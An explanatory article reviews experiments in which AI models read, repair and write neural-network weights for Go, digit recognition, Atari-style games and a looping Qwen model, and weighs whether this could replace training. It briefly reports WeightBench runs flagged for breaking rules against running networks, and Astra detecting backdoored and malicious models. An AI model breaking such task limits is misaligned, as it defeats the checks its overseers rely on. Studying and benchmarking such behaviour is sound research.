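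max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

However, comparing a stone with four neighbours this way takes three layers: one to compare the neighbours in pairs, one to compare the two winners, and one to compare the result with the stone's own number. Six hidden layers would allow only two rounds, so information could travel only two stones along a group. Groups in real games are often much longer. Astra may have found a scheme that needs fewer layers, but a network this shallow will probably misjudge some long groups, and it's impossible to tell from the rules of Go which of those mistakes lose games.

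### What practice games can correct

The rules also leave open how much each fact should count. An invented scoring formula for a move at point q might be

score(q) = 5 × captures + 4 × rescues − 20 × eye(q) + position(q)

Here "captures" is the number of opposing stones the move would take, "rescues" is the number of the player's own stones it would save from atari, and "position" is a small bonus for points near the centre. The rules define a capture exactly but don't specify whether it is worth 5 or 50. The best value depends on an average over many games, as with the decision to surface in Seaquest.

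A written network has few such constants, so a budget of 50 passes is useful. In a simple design, the 5 would appear in 81 output weights, one for each point, and Python could change them all at once. A designer can learn something about five or ten constants from 50 tests, but hardly anything about 1.5 million weights that vary separately.

Even so, the designer can't rely on win rates alone. With 128 games in a batch, 50 passes allow up to 6,400 games. If two networks are equally strong, the standard error of the win rate in one batch is

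√(0.5 × 0.5 / 128) = 0.044

About 95% of batches would then have a win rate between 41% and 59%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two versions' win rates, the designer would need about 4,400 games with each version, or 8,800 in all, which is more than the whole budget.

Studying lost games gives more information per game than the win rate does, because the record of a lost game includes the group that died and the moves that led to its death. Suppose the network loses 40 games, and in 30 of them it ignored a large group in atari. The designer then knows which part to rewrite. The fix may be to add a missing rule, which adjusting the existing constants could not have done.

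### Results against trained networks

Maier reports the win rates of Astra's networks written with no passes and with 50. Each small PPO network played 2,000 games against the version written without passes.

| Opponent | Astra's wins with no passes | Astra's wins with 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two small PPO networks | 54 to 55% | 81 to 84% |
| PPO network of the same size, trained on 20.5 million games | 26 to 43% | 70 to 79% |

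Over 2,000 games the standard error is about 1.1 points, so even the 54% is a small but real lead. The version written with 50 passes had about four times the odds of beating the small networks and, using the midpoint of each range, five to six times the odds of beating the large one. It improved against all three opponents, which suggests that Astra did more than find a trick that works against one of them.

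The largest PPO network had trained on over 3,000 times as many games as Astra could play within its budget. That ratio overstates PPO's advantage, because Astra had already learned from centuries of writing about Go that atari and eyes matter, while PPO had to learn this from wins and losses.

Astra wrote only one network for each budget, so some of the apparent improvement from test games may be ordinary variation between attempts. That variation can be large. Three Breakout networks that Goworek and colleagues had Astra write scored between 307 and 550. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole jump against the same-size opponent, but a second attempt with 50 passes could easily have given a different win rate.

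The players also sampled their moves, which may have favoured Astra. A player with a 2% chance of a disastrous move each turn will make at least one in 55% of 40-move games. Setting weights by hand can put the scores far enough apart to make such moves very rare, while PPO training benefits from keeping some randomness. Some of Astra's wins may therefore come from fewer random mistakes rather than a better strategy. Starting games from many different positions and having both networks always play their highest-scoring move would distinguish between these explanations.

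Neither player looked ahead, whereas strong Go programs use a network to suggest promising moves and then search through the possible replies. Without search, a network can easily misjudge a ladder, a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a fleeing group on the next move as it zigzags across the board. The outcome can depend on a single stone near the far edge, and a program that searches finds that outcome by playing out the chase.

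All the opponents were PPO networks that Takehi and colleagues had trained themselves. Without games against an established Go program, the results don't show how strong Astra's network is on a familiar scale. It could play at the level of a decent amateur, or of a weak beginner whose opponents were even weaker.

### The same loop on handwritten digits

Toumbourou calls the cycle of writing, testing and editing "LLM Descent", and tried it three times by having Claude Fable 5.2 write the digit network. Claude had 50 steps, and at each one it wrote a program that set all 5,994 weights using formulas or drawn strokes. The rules prohibited fitting, regression and searching.

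After each step, separate software ran the network on 10,000 training images. It returned only the accuracy, the loss (a measure of error) and a confusion matrix (a table of how often the network gave each answer for each true digit). Claude had less to work with than Astra had for Go, where Astra could play practice games and use PyTorch, a standard library for building and running neural networks. Toumbourou also held back 10,000 test images and never told Claude the scores on them. The final result came from the network with the lowest training loss.

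Claude's first attempt in the best run did much better on some digits than on others:

| True digit | Correct | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,022 of 1,064 | 2 (23 times) |
| 2 | 461 of 990 | 8 (271 times) |
| 5 | 492 of 915 | 6 (312 times) |
| 6 | 603 of 967 | 4 (266 times) |

A 5 and a 6 both have a curve at the bottom, but in a 6 the curve normally closes into a loop, so a loop detector should help separate them. Claude added detectors for loops and corners at step 3.

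The three runs reached 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% on the test images, and all were still improving when the steps ran out. The training loss started between 1.0 and 1.7 and ended between 0.26 and 0.37. For a classifier like this, the loss is normally the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right digit. A loss of 1.0 corresponds to a typical p of about 37%, and a loss of 0.26 to about 77%.

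Toumbourou finds it amazing that this is close to what the Adam optimiser achieves after 50 gradient steps. Claude had far less information per step. Each confusion matrix has 100 entries, of which only 90 can vary independently because the number of images of each digit is fixed, while Adam uses a separate slope for each of the 5,994 weights at every step. But 50 steps is very early in a normal training run and takes a computer very little time on a network this small. The fully trained digit network of Goworek and colleagues, which had a different structure, reached 96.7%.

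This result comes from three runs, so it is less likely to be a fluke than the Go result, which comes from a single network at each budget. But Toumbourou reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did considerably worse, so success depends on the model.

### From drawn templates to measured features

In the best run, Claude put its line detectors in the first layer. A small patch shows how a detector for vertical lines works:

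| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 |

If ink has the value 1 and blank paper 0, a vertical stroke through the middle column gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A horizontal stroke through the middle row gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, as does a solid patch of ink. Claude's patches were 5×5, but Toumbourou describes them as related to the Sobel filter, a classic edge detector.

The last layer contained the templates. For each digit, Claude gave positive weights to strokes where it expected them, such as a vertical line down the middle for a 1. It left empty half of the patches in the first layer and half of the channels in the second, which gave it room to add detectors later.

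Claude began testing its detectors at step 4 and worked mainly on corners from step 10. By step 18 the network classified 83% of the test images correctly. Claude then spent twelve steps measuring strokes. At step 31 it rebuilt the classifier from these measurements, which raised accuracy to 89%. It spent the last ten steps on calibration, which raised accuracy to 91.3%.

Measurement was difficult because Claude received no images, only the loss, the accuracy and the confusion matrix. One way to test a loop detector is to write a network that answers "1" whenever the detector responds and "0" otherwise. The network classifies digits very badly, but its confusion matrix shows how many images of each digit contain a detectable loop. A network that uses all ten answers can also sort the images by how strongly the detector responds. Toumbourou counts 22 measurement steps in the best run, and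 24 and 27 in the other two, so Claude spent about half its budget on measurement.

Claude used log-odds to turn such counts into weights. Suppose the loop detector responds to 900 of 1,000 sixes but only 100 of 1,000 fives, and a corner detector responds to 200 of the sixes and 600 of the fives. If both respond to a new image, the evidence for a 6 over a 5 is

ln(0.9 / 0.1) + ln(0.2 / 0.6) = 2.20 − 1.10 = 1.10

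This corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the digit is a 6, if fives and sixes are equally common. An output unit adds evidence in the same way, so the logarithms can go into the network as weights and biases. The method is called naive Bayes. It is "naive" because it treats the detectors as independent of each other once the digit is known, which is rarely quite true.

### Pattern recognition as in the 1990s

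Like the systems that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, Claude's networks have hand-designed features (here line, loop and corner detectors) followed by a classifier that depends on data. Toumbourou also studied the Go network from experiment 6 and found something very similar.

This fits the history of computer Go. Before deep learning, programmers wrote code to recognise liberties, atari and eyes, and decided how much each should count. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, still received the number of liberties as an input. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, received only the positions of the stones, the recent moves and whose turn it was. It learned everything else by playing against itself, and became much stronger than AlphaGo.

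Language models may go back to the older approach because setting a weight deliberately requires an idea of what the unit is for, and the ideas people have written down are things like "loop" and "atari". A trained network can use features that nobody has named. In both digit recognition and Go, learned features eventually did better than designed ones, so networks written by language models may run into the same limits as their human-made predecessors.

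Toumbourou is more hopeful, concluding that "there's a lot to learn from watching LLMs work". The detectors would have been familiar to a computer vision researcher in 1998. Claude's use of its feedback is more interesting, because it deliberately submitted poor classifiers to get information it needed about 10,000 images it couldn't see.

### When measuring becomes training

Toumbourou asks whether LLM Descent is a new way to train a network. If training means changing weights to reduce a measured error, Claude was training its network from the second step onwards, but it never did so if training requires a fixed formula to update the weights. The definition matters less than where each weight's value came from, and one can ask of any weight whether different data would have changed it.

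In the Go example, the weight of 2 on an opposing stone follows from the rules, not from practice games. If Astra had typed −2 by mistake, a lost game might have exposed the error, but correcting it would be debugging because the rules would still determine the right value. If Astra chose the 5 for a capture because 5 won more games than 4, however, it fitted that number to data, just as an optimiser would.

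Claude's digit network contains both kinds of weight. The line detectors came from formulas and would be the same for any handwriting, but the measured log-odds depend on the images. For example, if everyone closed the curve of their 5s, the loop detector would respond to more 5s and the log-odds weights would have to change.

Textbooks call this second kind of weight-setting training. Naive Bayes is a standard machine learning method, and to train it is to count. Counting also gives the answer that gradient descent would find. Suppose a model needs the probability p that a 6 has a detectable loop, and 900 of 1,000 examples do. The total loss is

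L = −900 ln p − 100 ln(1 − p)

and its slope is

dL/dp = −900/p + 100/(1 − p)

The slope is zero at p = 0.9, the observed share. Gradient descent would approach 0.9 in many small steps, while counting gives the same value in one step. The ban on fitting therefore applied to each program Claude submitted, but Claude did some fitting itself between submissions.

Naive Bayes and gradient descent differ when detectors overlap. Suppose a second loop detector always responds to the same images as the first. Naive Bayes counts the evidence twice and gives odds of 81 to 1 instead of the correct 9 to 1. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so it would reduce the two weights until their sum was correct. Claude had to deal with such overconfidence in another way, which may be one reason it ended with ten steps of calibration.

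The Qwen repair also counts partly as training by this distinction. Astra used no gradients, but it chose the strength of the edit based on test results, and Barry describes most of the search as solving a linear program by trial and error.

Kim (2026) used measurement much more extensively in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*. A language model wrote a program that collects statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text and stores them in 7.96 GiB of tables. These tables make up over 97% of the model's stored bytes and were built without gradient descent. Gradient descent then trained a network of 103 million weights that reads the tables.

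The combined model had a perplexity of 46.4 on documents it had not seen, compared with 52.1 for a model with the same number of parameters but no tables. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The tables helped, but the language model that wrote the program decided only which statistics to collect and how to store them. The values came from the text. If "York" follows "new" 300 times in 1,000, a table entry of 0.3 minimises the loss, for the same reason as the 0.9 above. These weights are therefore more accurately described as trained without gradients than as written.

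As in ordinary training, weights that come from data may also suit those examples better than new ones. Toumbourou guarded against this with the hidden test images, and Kim with unseen documents. For a Go network that Astra tunes on practice games, the equivalent would be to test it against an opponent that played in none of those games.

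## How to judge a claim that a model repaired or wrote a network

Hidden test images and fresh opponents show how good one finished network is. But the claims in the MIT post are about Astra, and a good network is only part of the evidence for them. Anyone who wants to check the rest can ask five questions:

1. What could the model see, compute and run?
2. How many times did it do the job, as opposed to how many times the researchers tested the result?
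3. How well would a simpler method have done?
4. What did the work cost, including the model's own computation?
5. Does the network work the way the model's explanation describes?

### What the model could see and run

A model that can run a network thousands of times may find a good edit by trial and error without understanding why it works. Ahmed warns about this in reports of weight editing, since trial and error alone can raise a benchmark score. A claim therefore needs to state what access the model had. Astra repairing a network from its raw numbers in one reply is a different achievement from Astra repairing one with Python and 50 batches of test runs.

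Honnibal argues that the MIT post blurs this difference. In their summary, Takehi and colleagues write that Astra can tell what a network does "just by looking at the raw weights", then introduce the Qwen repair with the word "Likewise". A reader could easily conclude that Astra also repaired Qwen by looking at raw weights, when it relied on Python and test runs. Honnibal compares this to a stage magician who performs the same trick by several methods, so that each performance rules out the audience's explanation of the previous one. Writing a small game network from scratch and improving a large existing model would imply a deep grasp of weights if one technique could do both, but much less if each job took a separate technique. Willison agrees that the two topics should be treated separately, and finds the work done without tools more interesting.

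Honnibal slightly overstates the role of Python in the game-playing networks. Astra used it for Go, but Honnibal's own table lists no Python for the car repair or the MinAtar networks. The car repair comes close to the single technique Honnibal has in mind, because Astra read a trained network and changed it in the same reply. That network was small, and the result doesn't carry over to language models. In experiment 7, Astra had Python but couldn't run the models, and it failed even to identify the sycophantic one.

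The researchers answered the complaint about Qwen's settings but don't seem to have replied publicly to this one. Their definition of weight-space programming rules out training loops but not Python, which suggests how they might reply. By that standard, a model does the same kind of work whether or not it uses Python. This is a reasonable way to define a field, but success on a 17,000-weight network without tools is not evidence that a model can repair a language model.

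Researchers also have to enforce the limits on access. *WeightBench* confines each model to a sandbox and traces its arithmetic on the weights, because a model could otherwise run the network by multiplying out the layers itself. Automatic checks for 28 kinds of violation flagged 39 of 312 runs. Nobody has reviewed those runs yet, so some may be false alarms, but with so many flagged, telling a model not to run the network does not seem to be enough. The MIT experiments enforce their limits through the audit of all 1,125 turns.

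### Repeating the test and repeating the feat

The repaired car succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)¹⁰²⁴

This drops to 5% when p is about 0.29%, so we can be 95% confident that the car fails less than about three times in a thousand on that level. The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, so the bound is meaningless if they were all identical.

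Either way, there was only one repair. By the same 95% standard, a single success rules out only success rates below 5%, because a model that succeeds at 5% of such repairs will get its first one right one time in twenty. If Astra repaired ten different stuck policies in ten attempts, that would rule out success rates below 74%.

The Go results have the same gap. The network Astra wrote without test runs scored about four standard errors above an even result against its two small opponents. A network only as strong as those opponents would do that less than once in 5,000 such matches. But the next network Astra writes might not be stronger than them.

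For Breakout, repeat runs let us compare the uncertainty from testing a network on a limited number of episodes with the variation between networks. If every return of the ball has the same chance of success, the standard deviation of single-episode scores is about equal to their average, so the average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 517 / √1000 = 16 points. The original network and the three that Goworek and colleagues had Astra write scored 517, 514, 550 and 307, which gives a standard deviation of 111. Testing each network on 10,000 episodes would reduce the standard error to 5 points but wouldn't reduce the variation between networks. A rough 95% interval for the average score of Astra's Breakout networks is 295 to 649. Even 295 is more than ten times what the MIT group's PPO network scored, so this result holds up. The original Seaquest score of 53 looks more like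 luck, since the repeat runs averaged 26.

Lehmann comes closest to measuring how often a model can write a working network. With feedback, Astra wrote three networks for each of the 20 unpublished games, and 31 of the 60 solved at least half of the episodes on hidden levels. Lehmann also took three networks written without feedback and chose the one that scored best on the visible levels. This selection alone gave 45 to 70% of the improvement that feedback gave.

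To judge a reported success, readers need to know how many attempts were made. If a method works one time in three, someone who tries it three times has about a 70% chance of getting at least one success to report. The MIT logs cover every reported experiment, but they wouldn't include any levels or prompts that the researchers tried and dropped.

Small samples are especially a problem when a model chooses between two options, as in the sycophancy test, where guessing had a one-in-eight chance of matching Astra. Goworek and colleagues ran two tests in which Astra read language models' weights as text, without code. In 7 of 10 runs of the first test, it picked out a model that they had poisoned with extra training. In 23 of 32 cases in the second, it picked the malicious one of two adapters (small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour). The success rates are almost the same,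 at 70% and 72%, but guessing would do at least as well 17% of the time in the first test and 1% in the second.

### The missing baselines

A baseline shows which part of an achievement was difficult. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) describes a good example, Carlos Toledo's test of the unedited Qwen with thinking turned off. The repairs and written networks need similar checks.

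**The same rule as ordinary code.** Maier calls this "the obvious baseline" for the written networks. It separates finding a good strategy from putting it into weights. Goworek and colleagues later supplied it for MinAtar by asking models for Python programs under the same conditions:

| Game | Astra's networks, average | Astra's program | Claude Opus 5.5's program | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
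| Breakout | 457 | 696 | 626 | 25 |
| Asterix | 66 | 127 | 74 | 55 |
| Seaquest | 26 | Lost to a technical failure | 180 | 89 |

Each program comes from a single run, but the Seaquest row still shows that a model can find a good written rule for the game without playing it, since Opus's program scored twice as much as the PPO network. On Lehmann's games, Astra's programs solved nearly all the hidden-level episodes, while its networks solved 56%.

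There seems to be no such comparison for Go. A Python program can count the liberties of a group of any length, so a match between one and Astra's network would show how much strength the network loses by having only six hidden layers.

The car result needs an even simpler check, which is to try a fixed list of moves that ignores the screen. Lehmann ran a check like this by replaying a known solution from the most similar visible starting position, and it solved only 2.5% of hidden-level episodes. But if the car always starts in the same place, "reverse for 40 steps, then drive forward" might work every time. The 1,024 successes would then be no evidence that the edited network responds to the car's position and speed.

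**A better-tuned PPO run** would show whether training can't solve the task or only failed with the settings the researchers chose. This check matters most for Breakout, where PPO has a published score of 679, and for the car, where holding each move longer might have been enough for training to succeed.

Briefly fine-tuning the faulty network would show how hard the fault was to fix. In *WeightBench*, no model repaired language models nearly as well as gradient descent did, although Astra was not tested. Half of the benchmark's reference solutions use something the models didn't have, such as example prompts to train on, so they prove that a repair exists but not that a model could have found it from the weights alone.

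**A simple search over weights** would show how much of the work required reasoning. Barry's linear program did this for the Qwen edit. For the car, a script could make thousands of random edits the same size as the repair and test each one in the simulator. If one in a thousand worked, the repair would look much less remarkable. For Go, a script could adjust a few constants in Astra's first network, using the same 50 batches of games.

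The last missing baseline is a human engineer with equal time.

### Could a human researcher have done it?

Goedecke thinks "a smart human ML researcher could perform all of these tasks". The main example is the Qwen repair, which Goedecke would have approached in essentially the same way as Astra. Goedecke adds that Heretic, an open-source tool for removing refusals from language models, uses much the same method.

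The argument is convincing for the experiments with Python. Astra found the copying heads with a published method, and programmers were writing Go rules about liberties and atari long before deep learning. Honnibal adds that engineers routinely write code to analyse and modify weights. The argument is weaker where it relies on hindsight, because Goedecke and Barry both knew what was wrong with Qwen and that a small edit could fix it. A fair trial would give several researchers a faulty model they had never seen, along with Astra's prompt, its 50 batches and about ten hours. Some would probably succeed, but without such a trial nobody knows what proportion.

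By contrast, the no-tools experiments are like giving a person a printed list of numbers and no calculator. At one number per second, reading the 17,253 weights of a game network would take almost five hours, but a patient researcher could still notice where the large numbers are and name the game. The car policy would take 48 hours just to read, and hardly anyone could then work out about 6,000 new values correctly without testing them.

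Writing the Breakout network by hand is more feasible. It has 815 non-zero weights, and many of them probably follow simple patterns such as column numbers. At ten seconds each, a person could write them in a little over two hours, though a single wrong sign might ruin the result.

Goedecke is probably right about the Python experiments and wrong about the car repair under Astra's conditions. The Python experiments matter more in practice, because an engineer repairing a network would use a computer. The no-tools results are mainly interesting because they show how much a model can work out without running code.

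### The full cost

Goworek and colleagues suspect that writing weights with a frontier model may cost more than training the network from scratch. A rough estimate supports this for small networks. Running a network takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and learning from a step takes about six. If PPO goes over each batch four times and the critic is as large as the policy, each step of play takes about 52 operations per policy weight. Training the Breakout network for 100 million steps would take about 10¹⁴ operations.

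OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's size. If Astra uses 100 billion weights for each token it reads or writes, a token costs 2 × 10¹¹ operations, and the comparison comes out like this:

| Network | PPO training | Astra tokens for the same arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100 million steps | About 500 |
| Breakout | 500 million steps | About 2,700 |
| Car | 1 billion steps | About 45,000 |
| Go | 20.5 million games of 60 moves | About 470,000 |

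Listing the Breakout network's 815 non-zero weights at four tokens each would take about 3,300 tokens before any reasoning, so Astra probably used more arithmetic than PPO. For the car, reading a prompt of roughly 700,000 tokens would take about 16 times as much arithmetic as the whole PPO run. But the PPO run never solved the level, so using less compute was no advantage. The comparison is closest for Go, because Astra could fill in 1.48 million weights with a short Python loop. These estimates leave out the compute needed to run the simulators and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

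Failed attempts also cost money. Claude Opus 5 ran out of output tokens before writing any weights in 10 of 12 runs at one reasoning setting, so it took an average of six runs to produce each network. The finished networks can also be slower than ordinary code. Those that models designed for Lehmann's games took a median of 36 milliseconds per move on an ordinary processor, while the Python players took 0.8 milliseconds.

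A repair can also cause damage elsewhere. *WeightBench* combines this with the other costs in one score:

score = gain × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

Here "gain" is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved, D is the drop on other tests, u is the size of the edit from 0 to 1, and c is the share of the test budget used. An edit that achieves half the possible gain, lowers results on other tests by 10%, has u = 0.2 and uses the whole budget scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.35. The formula rightly deducts much more for damage than for a large edit. But c counts only forward passes and other measurements of the network, so a model could reason for a million tokens without losing any points.

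### Testing the explanation

Maier classes self-reports as weaker evidence than measured results. Outsiders can't properly check how Astra arrived at an edit, because OpenAI hides Astra's full reasoning. But they can check Astra's account of what the edited network does by changing a particular part and comparing the result with what the account predicts.

A correct answer can come with a wrong explanation. Goworek and colleagues poisoned another small language model throughout its training, so that a certain keyword would make it write gibberish. Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs, each time because a few rare tokens had trained weights in that model but not in the clean one. Astra thought those tokens were the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. In one of the new games, Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. Because that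 action had the lowest bias, Astra thought the player avoided it. Both explanations were based on real features of the weights, which made the errors hard to spot.

Models have been more reliable about networks they wrote themselves. For five strong written networks, Lehmann predicted the effect of disabling each part that the models had named. Disabling the parts confirmed 14 of 17 predictions. For example, one model had described certain channels as a flood fill, a procedure that spreads out from one cell to find everything connected to it. Setting those channels to zero reduced the network's success rate from 97% to 0%. For Breakout, the two Python translations of Astra's network matched the design that Astra had described when writing the network.

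Someone could test the car repair in a similar way:

1. Subtract the original weights from the edited ones, and group the roughly 6,000 changes by the job that Astra's explanation gives them.
2. Predict what each group does before running anything. In the earlier two-unit example, removing the unit that detects forward motion should leave the car going back and forth around the switch point. Removing the other unit should make it stall on the ramp again.
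3. Restore the original weights one group at a time and run the car. This shows which groups it needs. Restoring some changes that the explanation treats as unimportant is a useful control, because almost any damage can break a network.
4. Start again from the original policy and add only the groups that the explanation calls essential. If the car fails, the explanation has left something out.
5. Shuffle the changes among the edited positions, and repeat this a thousand times. If many shuffled edits also get the car over the strip, the exact design didn't matter.

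Astra ran a version of the last test on Qwen when it replaced the looping direction with a random one. For Go, a tester could compare each "atari" unit with an exact calculation over thousands of positions, then disable the unit and see whether the network stops making captures. Toumbourou's study of the Go network found hand-crafted features, which fits Astra's description but doesn't show how much each feature contributes to winning.

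### Rating the car, MinAtar and Go results

| Question | Car repair | MinAtar networks | 9×9 Go networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Strong: one reply without code, after seeing one failure | Strong: one reply without code or test games | Fair: Python and up to 50 batches, with the limits stated |
| Repeats | Weak: 1,024 episodes, but one edit | Strong for Breakout; fair for Asterix and Seaquest | Weak: thousands of games, but one network per budget |
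| Baselines | Weak: only the unrepaired policy | Fair: programs do better, and PPO was probably under-tuned | Weak: only the researchers' own PPO networks |
| Cost | Fair: probably more arithmetic than PPO, but PPO failed | Weak: probably more arithmetic than PPO, for a worse player than a program | Unclear: depends on how many tokens Astra used |
| Explanation | Untested | Strong for Breakout; untested for the others | Fair: an outside study found similar features, but did not disable them |

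## Whether direct weight writing could replace training

Takehi and colleagues predict that language models will soon take over the optimisation of neural networks. Their experiments can't settle this, because each covers a small network or a single fault. The prediction also depends on their argument about why nobody used language models for this before, and on how much the new ability can improve.

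### The case for the prediction

For several years, researchers have used language models to improve text, starting with prompts and the programs around them, and recently including whole agent frameworks and the code and settings that train other models. *LLM은 신경망 가중치를 읽고 쓸 수 있을까요?* (2026), a Korean translation of the post's opening, gives two reasons why weights were the exception. Engineers tried language models on prompts because they had no principled way to improve a prompt step by step, but for weights they already had gradients. It was also natural to ask a language model to improve code, since people can do that by hand, but nobody can improve weights by hand, so that work was left to optimisers such as Adam.

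Takehi and colleagues think that a limit on people is no reason to keep language models away from weights, especially since optimisers use so little information. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the recent slopes and a running average s of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, it then changes the weight by

change = −η · m / √s

where η is the step size. If the slope is 14 every time, m / √s is 1 and the weight moves by a full step. If the slope alternates between 14 and −14, m stays close to zero and the weight hardly moves. The formula is the same for a weight in a Go network and a weight in a chatbot. A language model that knows what a unit is for can make a large change that no slope points to, as Astra did with the car after a billion steps of PPO had failed.

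The skill is also new and improving quickly. The Breakout network written by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, scored 14. Astra came out two months later, and all its networks for the standard game scored over 300. AI research skills in general are also improving rapidly, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The paper adds that these skills are getting harder to measure. An objection based on what Astra couldn't do in November 2026 may therefore not hold for long.

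### Starting weights for new architectures

Alex Zhang, one of the four MIT researchers, has suggested a more modest use, in which language models fill in the starting weights of new architectures. Engineers normally draw these weights at random. For a ReLU unit with n inputs, a common choice is a standard deviation of

√(2/n)

which keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers. With 512 inputs, that gives 0.0625. The rule uses the number of inputs and nothing else about the task. A language model could instead start a text model off with working copying heads, or a Breakout player with a prediction of where the ball will land, and training could improve on that. KBANN did something similar with logical rules in 1994.

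A network whose weights were written directly can work well but still be a poor starting point for training. In a ReLU unit with incoming weights w and an outgoing weight v, the gradient for v has the unit's output as a factor, and the gradients for w and the bias have v as a factor. If the weights and bias are all zero, these gradients are zero too, so gradient descent never changes the unit. Astra's Breakout network uses only 6 of its 32 first-layer units, so most of that layer might stay unused however long training continued.

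Very large weights are a separate problem because training changes them slowly. With a typical step size of 0.001, Adam needs about 500,000 updates to halve a weight of 1,000. An engineer would have to put small random numbers into the idle units and scale down the largest weights without breaking the written procedure. This sounds feasible, but none of the eight experiments tested it, because each ended when Astra submitted its weights.

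### The machine-code analogy

Goedecke compares editing weights directly to writing machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor runs, or altering compiled programs. Language models can already do both, which is impressive, but the best way to change a program is still to edit its source code and recompile it. Goedecke argues that the best way to update a model's weights is likewise to train it normally, and that language models will speed up AI research by improving training, "not by magically tweaking model weights directly".

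In this analogy, the source code is the architecture, the data and the reward, and gradient descent is the compiler. An engineer could fix the car's training by changing the source code so that some episodes start far from the ramp, which takes a few lines. The same lines would work for a hundred other levels, whereas Astra's edit applies to one network.

Unlike a compiler, which reliably turns source code into a program that does what the code says, training often doesn't produce what the engineer wanted. PPO, for example, had a correct reward for the car and still never found the run-up. When training fails like this, someone who can edit the weights directly has an advantage.

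Programmers also patch compiled programs when they don't have the source code, and users of open-weight models are often in a similar position. Anyone can download Qwen3.5-0.8B, but they can't rerun Alibaba's training with a correction. They can still train the finished model further, and Syed reduced the looping that way in a few minutes. So direct editing is needed only when nobody has suitable examples or a usable reward for correcting the fault, or when further training would disturb too much else.

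### What 0.8 billion weights would take

Listing Qwen3.5-0.8B's weights as text, as the prompt did for the car policy, would take about 3.2 billion tokens if each weight again takes about four:

| | Car policy | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 171,664 | 0.8 billion |
| Tokens to list them all | About 690,000 | About 3.2 billion |
| Time to write them at 100 tokens per second | About 2 hours | About a year |

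Rounding the weights to fewer digits might halve these figures, which wouldn't help much. The computation needed for reading grows faster than the figures in the table, because in a standard transformer each token attends to all the earlier ones. A prompt 4,700 times as long needs about 22 million times as many comparisons.

Reasoning also takes tokens. When Willison had a model running on a laptop identify Pac-Man, it used about 2.5 reasoning tokens per weight and took 46 minutes. At that rate, the laptop would need four years for 0.8 billion weights, and finding a fault is much harder than naming a game.

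Gradient descent handles this scale easily. Calculating every slope from one token of text takes six operations per weight, or 4.8 billion in total. A graphics processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second can do this in about 50 microseconds.

If "natively" means that a language model considers each weight in turn, the prediction fails for anything the size of a useful language model. But Astra repaired Qwen by finding one direction and writing a short program that applied a formula to 131,072 weights. It also used code to fill in the 1.48 million weights of the Go network. A program can set a billion weights as easily as a thousand, so the prediction could still hold in a weaker form, in which language models write programs that write weights.

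Such a program can't contain more information than its author put in. Stored at two bytes each, Qwen's weights take up 1.6 GB, 16,000 times as much as a long program of 100 kB. Much of that may be redundant, but not all of it. For example, recording which of 1,000 towns each of a million people was born in takes about 10 bits per person, or 1.25 MB in total, which is more than twelve times the size of the program even without the people's names. To get such facts into the weights, the program has to read them from somewhere else.

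### Regularities that nobody has stated

Even with unlimited tokens, an author can only write down what they can state as a procedure. That was enough for Breakout, but it isn't enough for language. English speakers say "strong tea" and "powerful computer", and rarely "powerful tea", but few could give a rule that predicts which adjective goes with which noun. A language model also needs the strength of each preference, because it has to assign a probability to each of tens of thousands of possible tokens after any piece of text.

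Training picks up these patterns, and others that no linguist has described, without anyone having to notice them. Each time "strong tea" appears in the data, gradient descent makes "tea" slightly more likely after "strong" in similar contexts.

Astra learned these regularities from an enormous amount of text, but it can't copy them from its own weights into another network. It can pass on only what it can put into words or code, which is much less than it can recognise. For example, it identified a playing card from 45,000 numbers in a text file, but the digit networks it wrote were right only half the time.

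Astra could pass on more of its unstated knowledge by labelling thousands of images, or writing thousands of texts, for a smaller network to learn from. Engineers routinely do this and call it distillation. It relies on training the smaller network by gradient descent, so it is a way for language models to improve training, as Goedecke expects.

Measuring the data also helps. Toumbourou's digit networks performed about as well as networks trained for 50 Adam steps once Claude could collect counts from the images. This can work on a much larger scale if a program does the counting.

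### Kim's mixture of counting and training

In Kim's language model, a small trained network reads tables of text statistics, which make up over 97% of the stored bytes. Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, designed the program that builds these tables. The tables supply most of the model's 18 "channels", each of which proposes a short, scored list of likely next tokens. Five channels use the last one to five tokens, three allow gaps between the tokens, and others use groups of synonyms, associations between concepts, or explicit rules. Another four look for patterns in the document the model is reading. The trained network learns how much to rely on each channel at each point in the text.

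This division of labour is sensible because counting can record how often one word follows another, but a rule for deciding whether that matters in the current sentence is much harder to write down. Kim leaves that decision to training.

Kim measures the benefit in perplexity. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

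If a model gives the right word probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 in three places, the product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. Kim's model had a perplexity of 46.4, against 52.1 for the model without tables, so the typical probability it gave the right word was 2.2% rather than 1.9%.

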